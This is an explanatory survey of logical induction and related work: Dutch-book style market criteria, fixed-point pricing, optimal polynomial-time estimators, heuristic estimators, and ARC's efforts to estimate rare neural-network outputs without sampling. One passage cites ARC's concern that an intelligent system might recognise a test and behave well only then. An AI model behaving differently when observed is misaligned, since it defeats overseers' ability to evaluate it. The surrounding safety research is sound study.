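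Most of the ideas behind logical induction were older. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used Dutch book arguments to defend the probability axioms in the 1930s, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as close in spirit to Hacking's weaker version of those arguments. Their decision to limit the opponent's computing time draws partly on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that philosophers working on logical uncertainty needed to take computational difficulty into account. Other researchers had built a learning algorithm from a market of bettors in 2012, but those bettors bet on ordinary events, while Garrabrant and colleagues let theirs bet on every sentence of a formal language.

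### A market in sentences

Each day in this market, a slow process outputs some theorems, much as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a public database. In the standard example, by day n the process has output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner also publishes its prices each day, and the aim is for them to be good long before the process outputs the theorems.

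A trader is a program that places orders to buy or sell shares at the day's prices. It is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. An efficient trader's running time can therefore grow from day to day, but not exponentially.

Suppose the reasoner prices both φ and "not φ" at $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1.00 and keep $0.20. It doesn't need to know which one is true, or even what φ is about. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the sale every day, and after 1,000 days it will be $200 ahead without having risked anything. A reasoner that meets the requirement cannot keep offering such prices.

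Other trades take a long time to pay off, and PA never settles some sentences, so the definition needs a way to value shares in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems announced so far. These assignments are the plausible worlds. Many of them are impossible possibilities, which later announcements will rule out.

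For example, suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Until the process outputs "φ or ψ", both sentences are false in some plausible worlds, so the trader might have lost its $5. Afterward, at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world. The shares are then worth at least $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

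Now let V(n, w) be the total value of a trader's cash and shares on day n in a plausible world w, counting from a start of zero. The trader exploits the market if both of these hold:

- There is a fixed amount b such that V(n, w) ≥ −b on every day n and in every world w plausible on that day.
- There is no such upper limit: for every number M, V(n, w) > M for some day n and some world w plausible on that day.

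A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. The limit on losses excludes gamblers who recover from each loss by betting more. The gains only have to occur in some plausible world.

This criterion weakens the classical Dutch book test just enough to allow logical uncertainty. While a digit of pi takes too long to compute, an efficient trader cannot pick out its correct value, and so cannot exploit a price of $0.10 on each of the ten possible values.

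### Orders that change gradually

Traders can see the day's prices before they trade, and the reasoner has to choose those prices with the traders' orders in mind. This circularity can leave the reasoner with no safe price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below $0.50". One trader buys a share of χ if its price is below $0.50 and sells one otherwise. At a price of $0.49, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. At $0.50, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents by selling a worthless share.

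Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, it can respond to prices with only limited precision.

Traders can still correct mistakes under this rule. For example, one trader compares φ with "not not φ", which must have the same truth value. If the first costs $0.50 and the second $0.60, the trader buys a tenth of a share of the first and sells a tenth of a share of the second, for a sure profit of one cent. Its orders shrink as the gap closes. The rest of this account describes abrupt trades, which the proofs smooth out in much the same way.

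### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because there are infinitely many efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues give a four-step program that produces such prices for any announcement process a computer can run.

1. **List the traders.** The program pairs every possible trading program with every polynomial time limit. If a trading program exceeds its limit or produces something other than valid orders, it places no orders that day. The list therefore includes every efficient trader and nothing else. Trader number k starts on day k, so only finitely many are active at once.
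2. **Cap their budgets.** The program makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could put a copy over its budget in some plausible world, and it stops the copy for good once the original trader could have lost that much. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades.
3. **Combine them.** A single trading firm places all the orders together, after multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b).
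4. **Set the prices.** The program looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The weights in the third step keep the firm's losses small. A copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which its weight reduces to b × 2^(−k−b). These losses sum to 2 over all traders and budgets, so the firm can never lose more than $2. But the firm still receives a fraction of any trader's gains. Suppose that trader 10 exploits the market and needs a budget of $5. The firm makes the same trades at a scale of 2^(−15), or 1/32,768. When the trader is $1 million ahead, this copy has earned the firm about $30.50, and the other copies have lost at most $2. If any efficient trader had unlimited possible gains, the firm would too, so the program only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

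The fourth step relies on a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer: any continuous rule that sends each point of a cube to a point of the same cube sends at least one point to itself. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, since each price is between 0 and 1. The rule used here raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. This rule is continuous because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices.

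At a fixed point, where the rule does not change any price, any sentence the firm still wants to buy must already cost $1, and any it still wants to sell must cost nothing. The firm cannot profit by paying $1 for a share worth at most $1, or by giving shares away. For example, if the firm would buy 0.7 − p shares of φ at a price of p, the fixed point is 0.7, where it places no order. If it would buy 1.2 − p shares, the fixed point is 1, where it buys a fifth of a share at a price of $1 per share.

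The fixed point may not consist of fractions that a program can write down, so the program tries lists of fractions one by one. It stops when it finds a list that limits the firm's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the sentences turn out. The firm's total gain stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

This search is extremely slow. To test a single list of prices for m sentences, the program may have to check 2^m combinations of true and false, and it is unknown how many lists it must test. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time. They call it "abysmal" in one place and "underspecified" in another, the latter because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

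### Prices that settle and fit together

Most proofs that logical inductors reason well describe a trader that would get rich if they did not. Suppose the price of φ keeps falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader that buys one share at each low and sells it at the next high gains at least 20 cents each time and never holds more than one share. This would exploit the market, which a logical inductor does not allow, so the price of every sentence must converge. A trader that bought 10 shares during one dip, 100 during the next and 1,000 during the one after that would not count as exploiting the market, because its possible losses would have no limit.

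This argument works for any order in which a program announces the theorems, so Demski's troll cannot keep a logical inductor's probability moving up and down forever. But the proof puts no limit on how many times the probability can swing before it settles.

The prices are also coherent in the limit. If a theorem's price stayed at $0.90 after the theorem was announced, a trader could buy a share every day and make 10 cents on each. If φ and ψ are mutually exclusive and the price of "φ or ψ" stayed different from the sum of their prices, a trader could buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other. Demski's 2012 prior was already coherent and approximable, so this guarantee alone was not an advance. Garrabrant and colleagues chiefly claim that logical induction's probabilities become reasonable before proofs are available.

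### Getting ahead of the proofs

A program might print 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though PA has no general proof that it always will. PA can prove it for any particular input from a record of the run, but the runs could be so long that the announcement for input n comes on day 2ⁿ, which for input 50 is more than 10^15 days away.

A logical inductor learns to trust theorems before they are proved. As n grows, its price on day n for "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches $1. If that price kept dropping below $0.95, a trader could buy one share, wait for the announcement, collect a profit of at least 5 cents and then buy another. The waits would become enormous, but the total profit would have no limit. Prices also approach $1 for any series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the logical inductor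 to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

Relations between claims work in the same way. The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on input n approach a total of $1, even while nobody can tell which claim is true. If exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, their prices approach a total of $3. Inductive coherence, one of MIRI's two partial solutions from earlier in 2016, follows as a special case.

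The other half of the problem was to assign probabilities that match frequencies. For example, the market can trade on digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for any trader to compute the digits in time. If no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are more likely than the rest to be a 7, even by looking at the market's prices, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10. If the price stayed at $0.08, a trader could keep buying shares and gain an average of 2 cents on each. For the same reason, a logical inductor passes the Benford test if the test's first digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

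A market can combine logical relations with frequencies because each trader can correct one kind of mistake and ignore everything else. Suppose an efficient program lists infinitely many distant digits of pi, each provably odd but otherwise unpredictable. Some traders buy all five odd values whenever their prices add up to less than $1. Others notice that each odd value comes up a fifth of the time. Together they push each price toward $0.20. Neither inductive coherence nor a count of all digits could guarantee this result. But these theorems concern infinite sequences. They do not determine the prices of one particular digit's possible values on any particular day, even if somebody proves that the digit is odd.

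Similar trades keep the market calibrated. If only 70 percent of the claims priced near $0.80 turned out to be true, a trader could sell shares in them and gain an average of 10 cents on each. But the guarantee has to allow for bad luck. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where all the claims in a group are true if a certain distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. The right price for each claim is $0.50, yet after a group of a billion true claims, the reasoner will look badly calibrated. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. The average error does shrink to 0 for good if a quick computation can settle each claim before the next prediction.

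Calibration by itself is a weak property, because a forecaster whose 80 percent predictions come true too rarely can fix its record by giving 80 percent to some things it is certain of. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no efficient rule can pick out an endless series of claims for which the frequency of true claims converges but the logical inductor's probabilities are too high or too low on average.

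### Keeping an open mind

The price of a sentence that PA does not refute cannot approach $0. A trader can buy one share when the price falls to $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on, without ever spending more than $1. On every day, the sentence is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1. If the price approached $0, the trader would keep buying shares, and its possible gains would have no limit. The logical induction criterion rules this out because it counts possible gains, even if PA never settles the sentence and nobody ever pays the trader. A similar argument shows that the price of a sentence PA cannot prove cannot approach $1.

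The limiting price of a sentence also stays above C × 2^(−k), where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. A logical inductor that starts with no arithmetic gives a positive probability to all of PA's infinitely many axioms being true together. In the limit, it also predicts sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff induction does, up to a constant factor. The shares can represent bits in a webcam image instead of mathematical claims, so one market can handle both logical and empirical uncertainty.

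A logical inductor can approach certainty about each instance of a general law without approaching certainty about the law itself. As n grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer" approaches $1, even if the limit on symbols is replaced by a computable function that grows much faster than n. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the price of "PA is consistent" stays below $1 forever. Logical inductors therefore violate the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that various authors had wanted from a reasoner, and logical inductors have twelve of them. Two of the twelve, computability and resistance to efficient traders, were design goals, and the other ten follow from those. No reasoner could have all seventeen, since Sawin and Demski had shown that some of them conflict.

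### What it believes about itself

Arithmetic can describe any program, including the one that sets the prices, so some of the sentences traded are about the market's own prices. A logical inductor learns to price these accurately too. For large enough n, if the price of the nth sentence in some series is clearly above $0.70 on day n, then the claim that its price that day is above $0.70 will itself be priced at nearly $1 on the same day.

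Logical induction also handles self-referential sentences. Let χₙ be "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.80". Its price on day n approaches $0.80 as n grows, ending up so close that traders cannot tell on which side it will fall. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining that a friend with a precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80 percent and the claim becomes false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability drops and the claim becomes true. The only stable belief is so near 80 percent that you can't predict which side of it the scanner will show.

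A logical inductor's probabilities also come to match its predictions of its own later probabilities. Suppose φ costs $0.50 today, while a contract that pays whatever φ costs on some later day sells for $0.70. A trader can buy φ, sell the contract, and then sell φ on the later day to cover the payment. The trader keeps 20 cents whatever the later price is. So today's price has to match the price the market expects later. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger result. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 0.95, then on that supposition it gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95 now.

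Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for a system that relies on proof alone. Logical inductors can have it because their trust is approximate and fails exactly where it should. Take the sentence "my later price will be below $0.50". If a logical inductor supposes that this price will be exactly $0.50, it gives the sentence a probability near 0, because the sentence would then be false. If it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to $0.50, it gives a probability of about one half. A logical inductor can trust the same market at a later date, with more theorems and more traders. This doesn't settle whether an agent should trust a successor that works in some other way, which was the harder part of the problem of Vingean reflection.

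### Guarantees without dates

All these results concern what happens eventually, and the criterion allows bad prices before then. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days. So an agent that has to decide today whether to launch a program cannot rely on the criterion to ensure that today's probability is reasonable, even if its reasoner provably satisfies the criterion.

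The early prices of a working logical inductor could be absurd. Before the market has learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, it might price "φ and ψ" at $0.12 and ψ alone at $0.01. Dividing the first price by the second would give φ a probability of 1,200 percent if ψ is true, so the definition of conditional probability has to cap the result at 1.

No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long to wait before its price stays close to $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and give a day from which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Anyone could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, the search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1, so for some margin the price will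 be too low after the given day. But Church and Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem.

The choice of traders also matters. Polynomial time is a mathematical convenience, and a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would produce a faster inductor that misses more patterns, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber". Within a given class, a trader's weight depends on its position in the list. A useful trader at position 1,000 has a weight below 2^(−1000), so its trades hardly affect the prices until its profits are astronomically large. For sentences that PA leaves undecided, there is never a proof or disproof to correct the influence of the list's order.

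Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the algorithm was never meant for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but whose basic method, consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones, is common in machine learning. They also proposed an experiment that would take a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, find approximately stable prices with standard optimization methods, and test whether those prices follow the logical patterns in the subject. They left this as an open empirical question in 2016. The analogy makes the experiment worth trying, but ensemble methods are trusted because they work in practice, and the theorems don't show whether a small market would work too.

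An agent with a deadline needs to choose which statements to work on, and even a fast version of the logical induction algorithm would have no mechanism for doing so. A person who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true can concentrate on statements that might imply or refute it. The algorithm works through its list of traders regardless of which question matters, so an agent cannot use it to judge whether another hour of computing is worthwhile.

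### Supposing what is false

A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could have answered that some elliptic curves would lack a kind of symmetry called modularity. After Andrew Wiles completed his proof of the theorem in 1994, formal logic allowed any answer, including that 1 equals 2, but the mathematician's answer still seems better. A decision-maker needs answers like this about what would follow from actions it will not take.

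Logical inductors offer some hope here. Before a theorem is announced, it is false in some plausible worlds, and traders have had time to make the prices consistent in those worlds too. The conditional probabilities may then be sensible, particularly if the proof takes a long time to arrive, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that they will be. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with its axioms gives another logical inductor, with all the guarantees. The guarantees no longer apply if the axioms refute the sentence, because adding it makes the axioms contradictory.

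When a claim is very unlikely, a tiny pricing error can greatly change the probabilities conditional on it. Suppose that "Fermat's last theorem is false" costs $0.0001, and that the same claim joined to "some elliptic curves are not modular" costs $0.00009. The conditional probability of the second claim given the first is 0.9. If the joint claim were mispriced at $0.00004, the conditional probability would be 0.4, but a trader who spotted the mistake could earn only $0.00005 per share by correcting it. Similarly, as an agent becomes more certain that it will not take some action, traders have less incentive to correct the market's estimates of that action's consequences.

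The puzzle of old evidence remains partly open for a different reason. A logical inductor gets better at recognizing patterns in facts it already has, and in this weak sense an old observation can support a new theory. But it finds its "theories" by going through every efficient trading program in turn, and nothing in that process corresponds to the years of work that led Einstein to general relativity.

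It is also hard to see why a logical inductor's probabilities change. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), presents the criterion as a "partial solution" and acknowledges that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent". A Bayesian can identify the evidence that changed a probability and calculate its effect, whereas a price in the inductor's market moves because a fixed-point search has balanced the orders of many programs. The paper leaves open whether there is a more principled account of each step.

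### Ten years later

By 2026, logical induction had become a standard reference. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, introduces it through a prisoner's dilemma in which two programs can read each other's code before they choose. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. PA can verify that if a proof of their mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they cooperate. The theorem that stopped an agent from vouching for its successor here lets two agents cooperate, and an opponent that defects can't exploit either of them.

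A time-limited FairBot can only find a proof that its opponent will cooperate or fail to find one. This is a weakness because an unfamiliar program may well cooperate without offering a short proof that it will. Levine suggests that an agent could use logical induction to assign a probability to cooperation in the meantime and revise it as more theorems are proved. The agent would still need a way to decide what to do with that probability. The opponent may be reading the agent's code too, so the agent has to consider what the opponent would do if the agent made a choice that it will not in fact make. Levine ends the discussion with an open problem about FairBot, which is how much longer the proofs in a time-limited version of Löb's theorem have to be.

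Related work on ideal predictors has addressed a weakness of Solomonoff induction, which can fail to learn a rule that covers only part of its data, such as "every second bit repeats the one before", when the other bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with access to a reflective oracle does learn such partial rules. The proof compares the predictor with a rival that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The rival resembles a trader that corrects one mistake in the prices and doesn't bet on anything else. Kusum uses the same comparison to show that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. These results depend on the oracle, whose answers a program can at best approach in the limit, whereas a program can compute every price of a logical inductor in finite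 time.

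## Can the problem be approached from particular computations instead of from logic?

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, but an agent with a deadline usually faces one particular computation. It needs an estimate of the result and a way to decide whether to keep computing. Some researchers have started from that situation instead of from logic. Their methods cover far fewer questions, but some include a way to check how good an estimate is given the work that went into it.

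### Computation as an action with a cost

In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz at Stanford University, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a program should choose its computations as it chooses its other actions, by weighing the expected gain against the cost. Horvitz studied emergency medicine, where a computer can refine its advice only while the patient's condition gets worse. Russell and Wefald, whose 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* develops the theory, defined the value of a computation as

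expected payoff of the action chosen afterward − expected payoff of the action that looks best now − cost of the time.

The agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts as soon as no computation has a positive one.

The agent that was deciding whether to launch a program can use this rule. Launching is worth 15p − 5, so at p = 0.4 it expects to gain 1. Suppose an hour of analysis would move p to 0.7 or to 0.1, with equal chances. At 0.7 the agent would launch and expect to gain 5.5, and at 0.1 it would not launch and gain nothing. The average is 2.75, so the analysis is worth 1.75, before subtracting anything for the hour it takes. Now suppose the hour would move p only to 0.45 or 0.35. The agent would launch in both cases, so the analysis is worth nothing.

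Working out the value of every possible series of computations would take longer than running them. Russell and Wefald therefore valued each computation as if it were the last one before acting, which can make an agent stop too early. If p fell to 0.35, for example, another hour might move it to 0.5 or 0.2, and at 0.2 the agent would avoid a bad launch. A plan that includes this second hour is worth 0.5 before costs, but the rule gives the first hour a value of 0. They acknowledged that their assumption does not hold in general. Still, their program for the board game Othello clearly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

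To apply the rule, an agent needs probabilities for a computation's possible results before running it, and these are logical probabilities. Russell and Wefald took them from records of earlier computations, such as how much a deeper search had usually changed the evaluation of a position. That works if the agent has run many similar computations, but in unfamiliar cases it needs another source of probabilities.

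### The best guess a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet. A car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is not prime. About 6 percent of numbers of that size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance. Mental arithmetic shows that it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 22 percent, so the bet is worth taking, although it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

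Anyone can settle this bet in a predictable time by testing the number. By contrast, a bet that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors might stay open forever. Kosoy therefore does not assign probabilities to all sentences. The starting point is a family of questions, such as "is x prime?", and a probability distribution that determines how often each question of size k comes up. The goal is a program P that answers each question with a number, in a time bounded by a polynomial in k. Let f(x) be 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

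average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where the averages are over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. P may make large errors, as long as no other fast program makes noticeably smaller ones.

Cryptography provides a simple example. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that for some of these, no fast program can use the output to guess a certain bit of the input better than chance. The optimal estimate for that bit is then always 1/2, even though the output may determine it completely.

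Kosoy proved that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Among questions given an estimate between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of "yes" answers approaches that range as k grows, if such questions remain common enough. Estimates add for mutually exclusive properties, and they multiply for two properties if knowing about one doesn't help a fast program with the other. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

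Kosoy even has a partial result about reasoning from false suppositions. It concerns the probability that x has property L if it has property M. If the optimal estimate for M never gets too close to 0, any two optimal estimators for this conditional probability nearly agree on average, even when many of the inputs lack M. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for something similar from logical inductors but could not prove it. However, Kosoy's guarantee does not cover cases where a fast program can tell that x lacks M. An agent that already knows what it will do faces such a case when it considers doing something else.

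Optimal estimators do not always exist. Kosoy proved that one does, under a looser standard for ε(k), if a fast program can generate random questions along with their answers. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but a program can easily choose two primes and multiply them. The product is the question, and the two primes are the answer. Kosoy's estimator generates l⁴ such examples, tries every program of at most l bits on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error to answer the new question. With l = 20, it would test about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples.

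The Benford test shows how an optimal estimator can fail to exist. The test has only one question of each size, which is whether the nth number starts with a 1. At each size, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" makes no error, and an optimal estimator would have to do almost as well. It would therefore have to be almost exactly right on nearly every question. No fast program is likely to manage that, and the sensible guess of 0.301 is not accurate enough. Garrabrant and colleagues could recognize 0.301 as the right answer because they judged the whole series together, whereas Kosoy's definition compares programs separately at each size.

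### Presuming independence

A third approach uses the kind of argument that produced the 22 percent for the license plate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the way mathematicians often estimate the probability that A and B are both true. If they know of no connection between the two, they use P(A) × P(B), and they revise the estimate if somebody finds one. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded the year before.

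They wanted to turn this habit into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always gives a best guess, which further arguments can change. A proof checker instead takes a statement and a supposed proof. A valid proof settles the statement for good, but if the proof fails, the checker gives no verdict on the statement.

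The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ shows how such arguments work and how they can fail. Choose n and a, and let b be any whole number from 1 to a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ. About (2^(1/n) − 1) × a of them are nth powers, because c must lie between a and 2^(1/n) × a. If having one form is independent of having the other, the expected number of solutions for this a is

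a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2).

For values of a between N and 2N, there are N such terms, each roughly proportional to N^(2−n), so the expected number of solutions at that scale is proportional to N^(3−n).

| n | Expected solutions at scale N | Estimated chance of any solution | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | proportional to N | 100% | infinitely many |
| 3 | the same at every scale | 100% | none |
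| 4 | proportional to 1/N | 2.8% | none |
| 5 | proportional to 1/N² | 0.14% | none |

For n = 4 and above, the expected numbers of solutions shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and most of the remaining chance of a solution comes from small values of a, which can be checked directly. For a = 6 and n = 4, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105, which is not a fourth power. This check lowers the estimated chance of a solution from 2.8 percent to 2.3. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, and Christiano and colleagues lower the estimate to 1.4 percent to account for this. Fourth powers are also more common near the bottom of the range, which raises the estimate to 1.7 percent, and they leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2. After a modest number of further checks, the estimated chance that there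 is no solution reaches 99.99 percent.

For n = 3 the argument gives the wrong answer. It predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100 and about three up to a million, and the expected total grows without limit. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The argument fails because solutions at different scales are not independent. An algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated chance of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

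The original estimate of 100 percent allowed for luck but not for the possibility that somebody would discover new structure. Mathematicians who use such estimates therefore have to judge separately how likely they are to have missed something. Even so, the simple estimate can be more accurate than a famous mathematician's guess. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, though very rare ones, and Noam Elkies found the first in 1988.

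No existing program can handle such arguments in general. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs. Irrelevant arguments should not affect it, nor should repeating or rearranging arguments. It should also presume independence until an argument gives a reason not to. They knew of no estimator with all six. Even in one of their small examples, a circuit with three input bits, treating the gates as independent gives a probability of about 0.47 that the output is 1. The correct value is 0.25, because two of the gates share an input. They designed an estimator that can track such correlations, but its probability estimates were often below 0 or above 1.

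*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, a logical inductor's current price comes to match its forecast of its later price. But Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who, like Demski's trolls, searches for valid but misleading arguments can usually push even a good estimator in the wrong direction.

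Christiano and colleagues want to write down the rules behind heuristic arguments, rather than develop a general theory of belief. A logical inductor would raise its price for a conjecture in response to a good heuristic argument only after learning that such arguments predict well. Christiano and colleagues think people are in the same position, having noticed that these arguments often work. MIRI wanted to understand how an AI system should reason about computations it has not finished, whereas Christiano and colleagues mainly want a way to reason about neural networks. They do not assume that the networks themselves reason in this way.

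### Estimating what a neural network will do

The owner of a neural network can read all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so has the complete program. Given how often each input occurs, the chance that the network produces a disastrous output is a mathematical fact, even if nobody has worked it out. People usually estimate this chance by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the disastrous outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, explains why this fails for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, seeing one would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

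*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tests two alternatives to sampling on small language models. ARC chose a simple setting in which the model always outputs the token (a word or part of a word) that it ranks highest, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular rare token. One method searched for inputs that produce the token and corrected for the bias this search introduced. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's scores for tokens and extrapolated to the rare case. The search worked better, but both beat ordinary sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* covers this work and ARC's later move to simpler networks and more theory.

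That later work centers on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network, there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, is on average at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a person. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. For example, suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with n input bits, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ because it has no information connecting those inputs to the rest.

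This is nearly the opposite of the approach to the Benford test, where a program found the right probability by counting earlier cases. ARC gives up that kind of evidence because it worries that a highly intelligent system might recognize a test and behave well only then. The principle is very ambitious. It implies, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

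By the end of 2025, ARC had mechanistic methods that matched sampling on several problems with random inputs, such as estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of many random planes. The most detailed results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, as they are before training. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. The paper's algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output on random inputs, without running the network.

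The algorithm describes the values in each layer with statistics called cumulants. The first are averages, and the second are covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from a bell-shaped distribution. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the cumulants layer by layer, ignoring nearly all of those above a chosen order, K. In effect, this amounts to assuming that larger groups of units are unrelated except through the relationships the algorithm already tracks.

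For a fixed number of layers with n units each, Wu and colleagues proved that the algorithm can reach a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². They assumed that the required error is small and that each unit applies a polynomial to its input. Their experiments instead used a more common function, which replaces negative values with zero, and measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network. With 256 units per layer, their best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, those versions did worse than sampling when K was 4.

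They also estimated how often a network's final values would exceed a threshold, using as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was less than 30 percent even for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. This is the strongest evidence so far that reasoning about a network's structure can reveal risks that testing would miss, but the networks were untrained.

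Training makes the problem much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, ARC analyzed a network with 10 weights and correctly predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 after a handful of calculations. For lists of three, its method was about as efficient as sampling on a network with 32 weights. For lists of ten, the network has 432 weights and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 hidden units do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But it could not turn this into an accurate estimate of how often the network succeeds, and it would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

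### Obstacles within the program

ARC described even its first step, the work on random networks, as incomplete because its methods break down as networks get deeper. In June 2026 it announced a public contest, with planned prizes of at least $100,000, to find better estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers.

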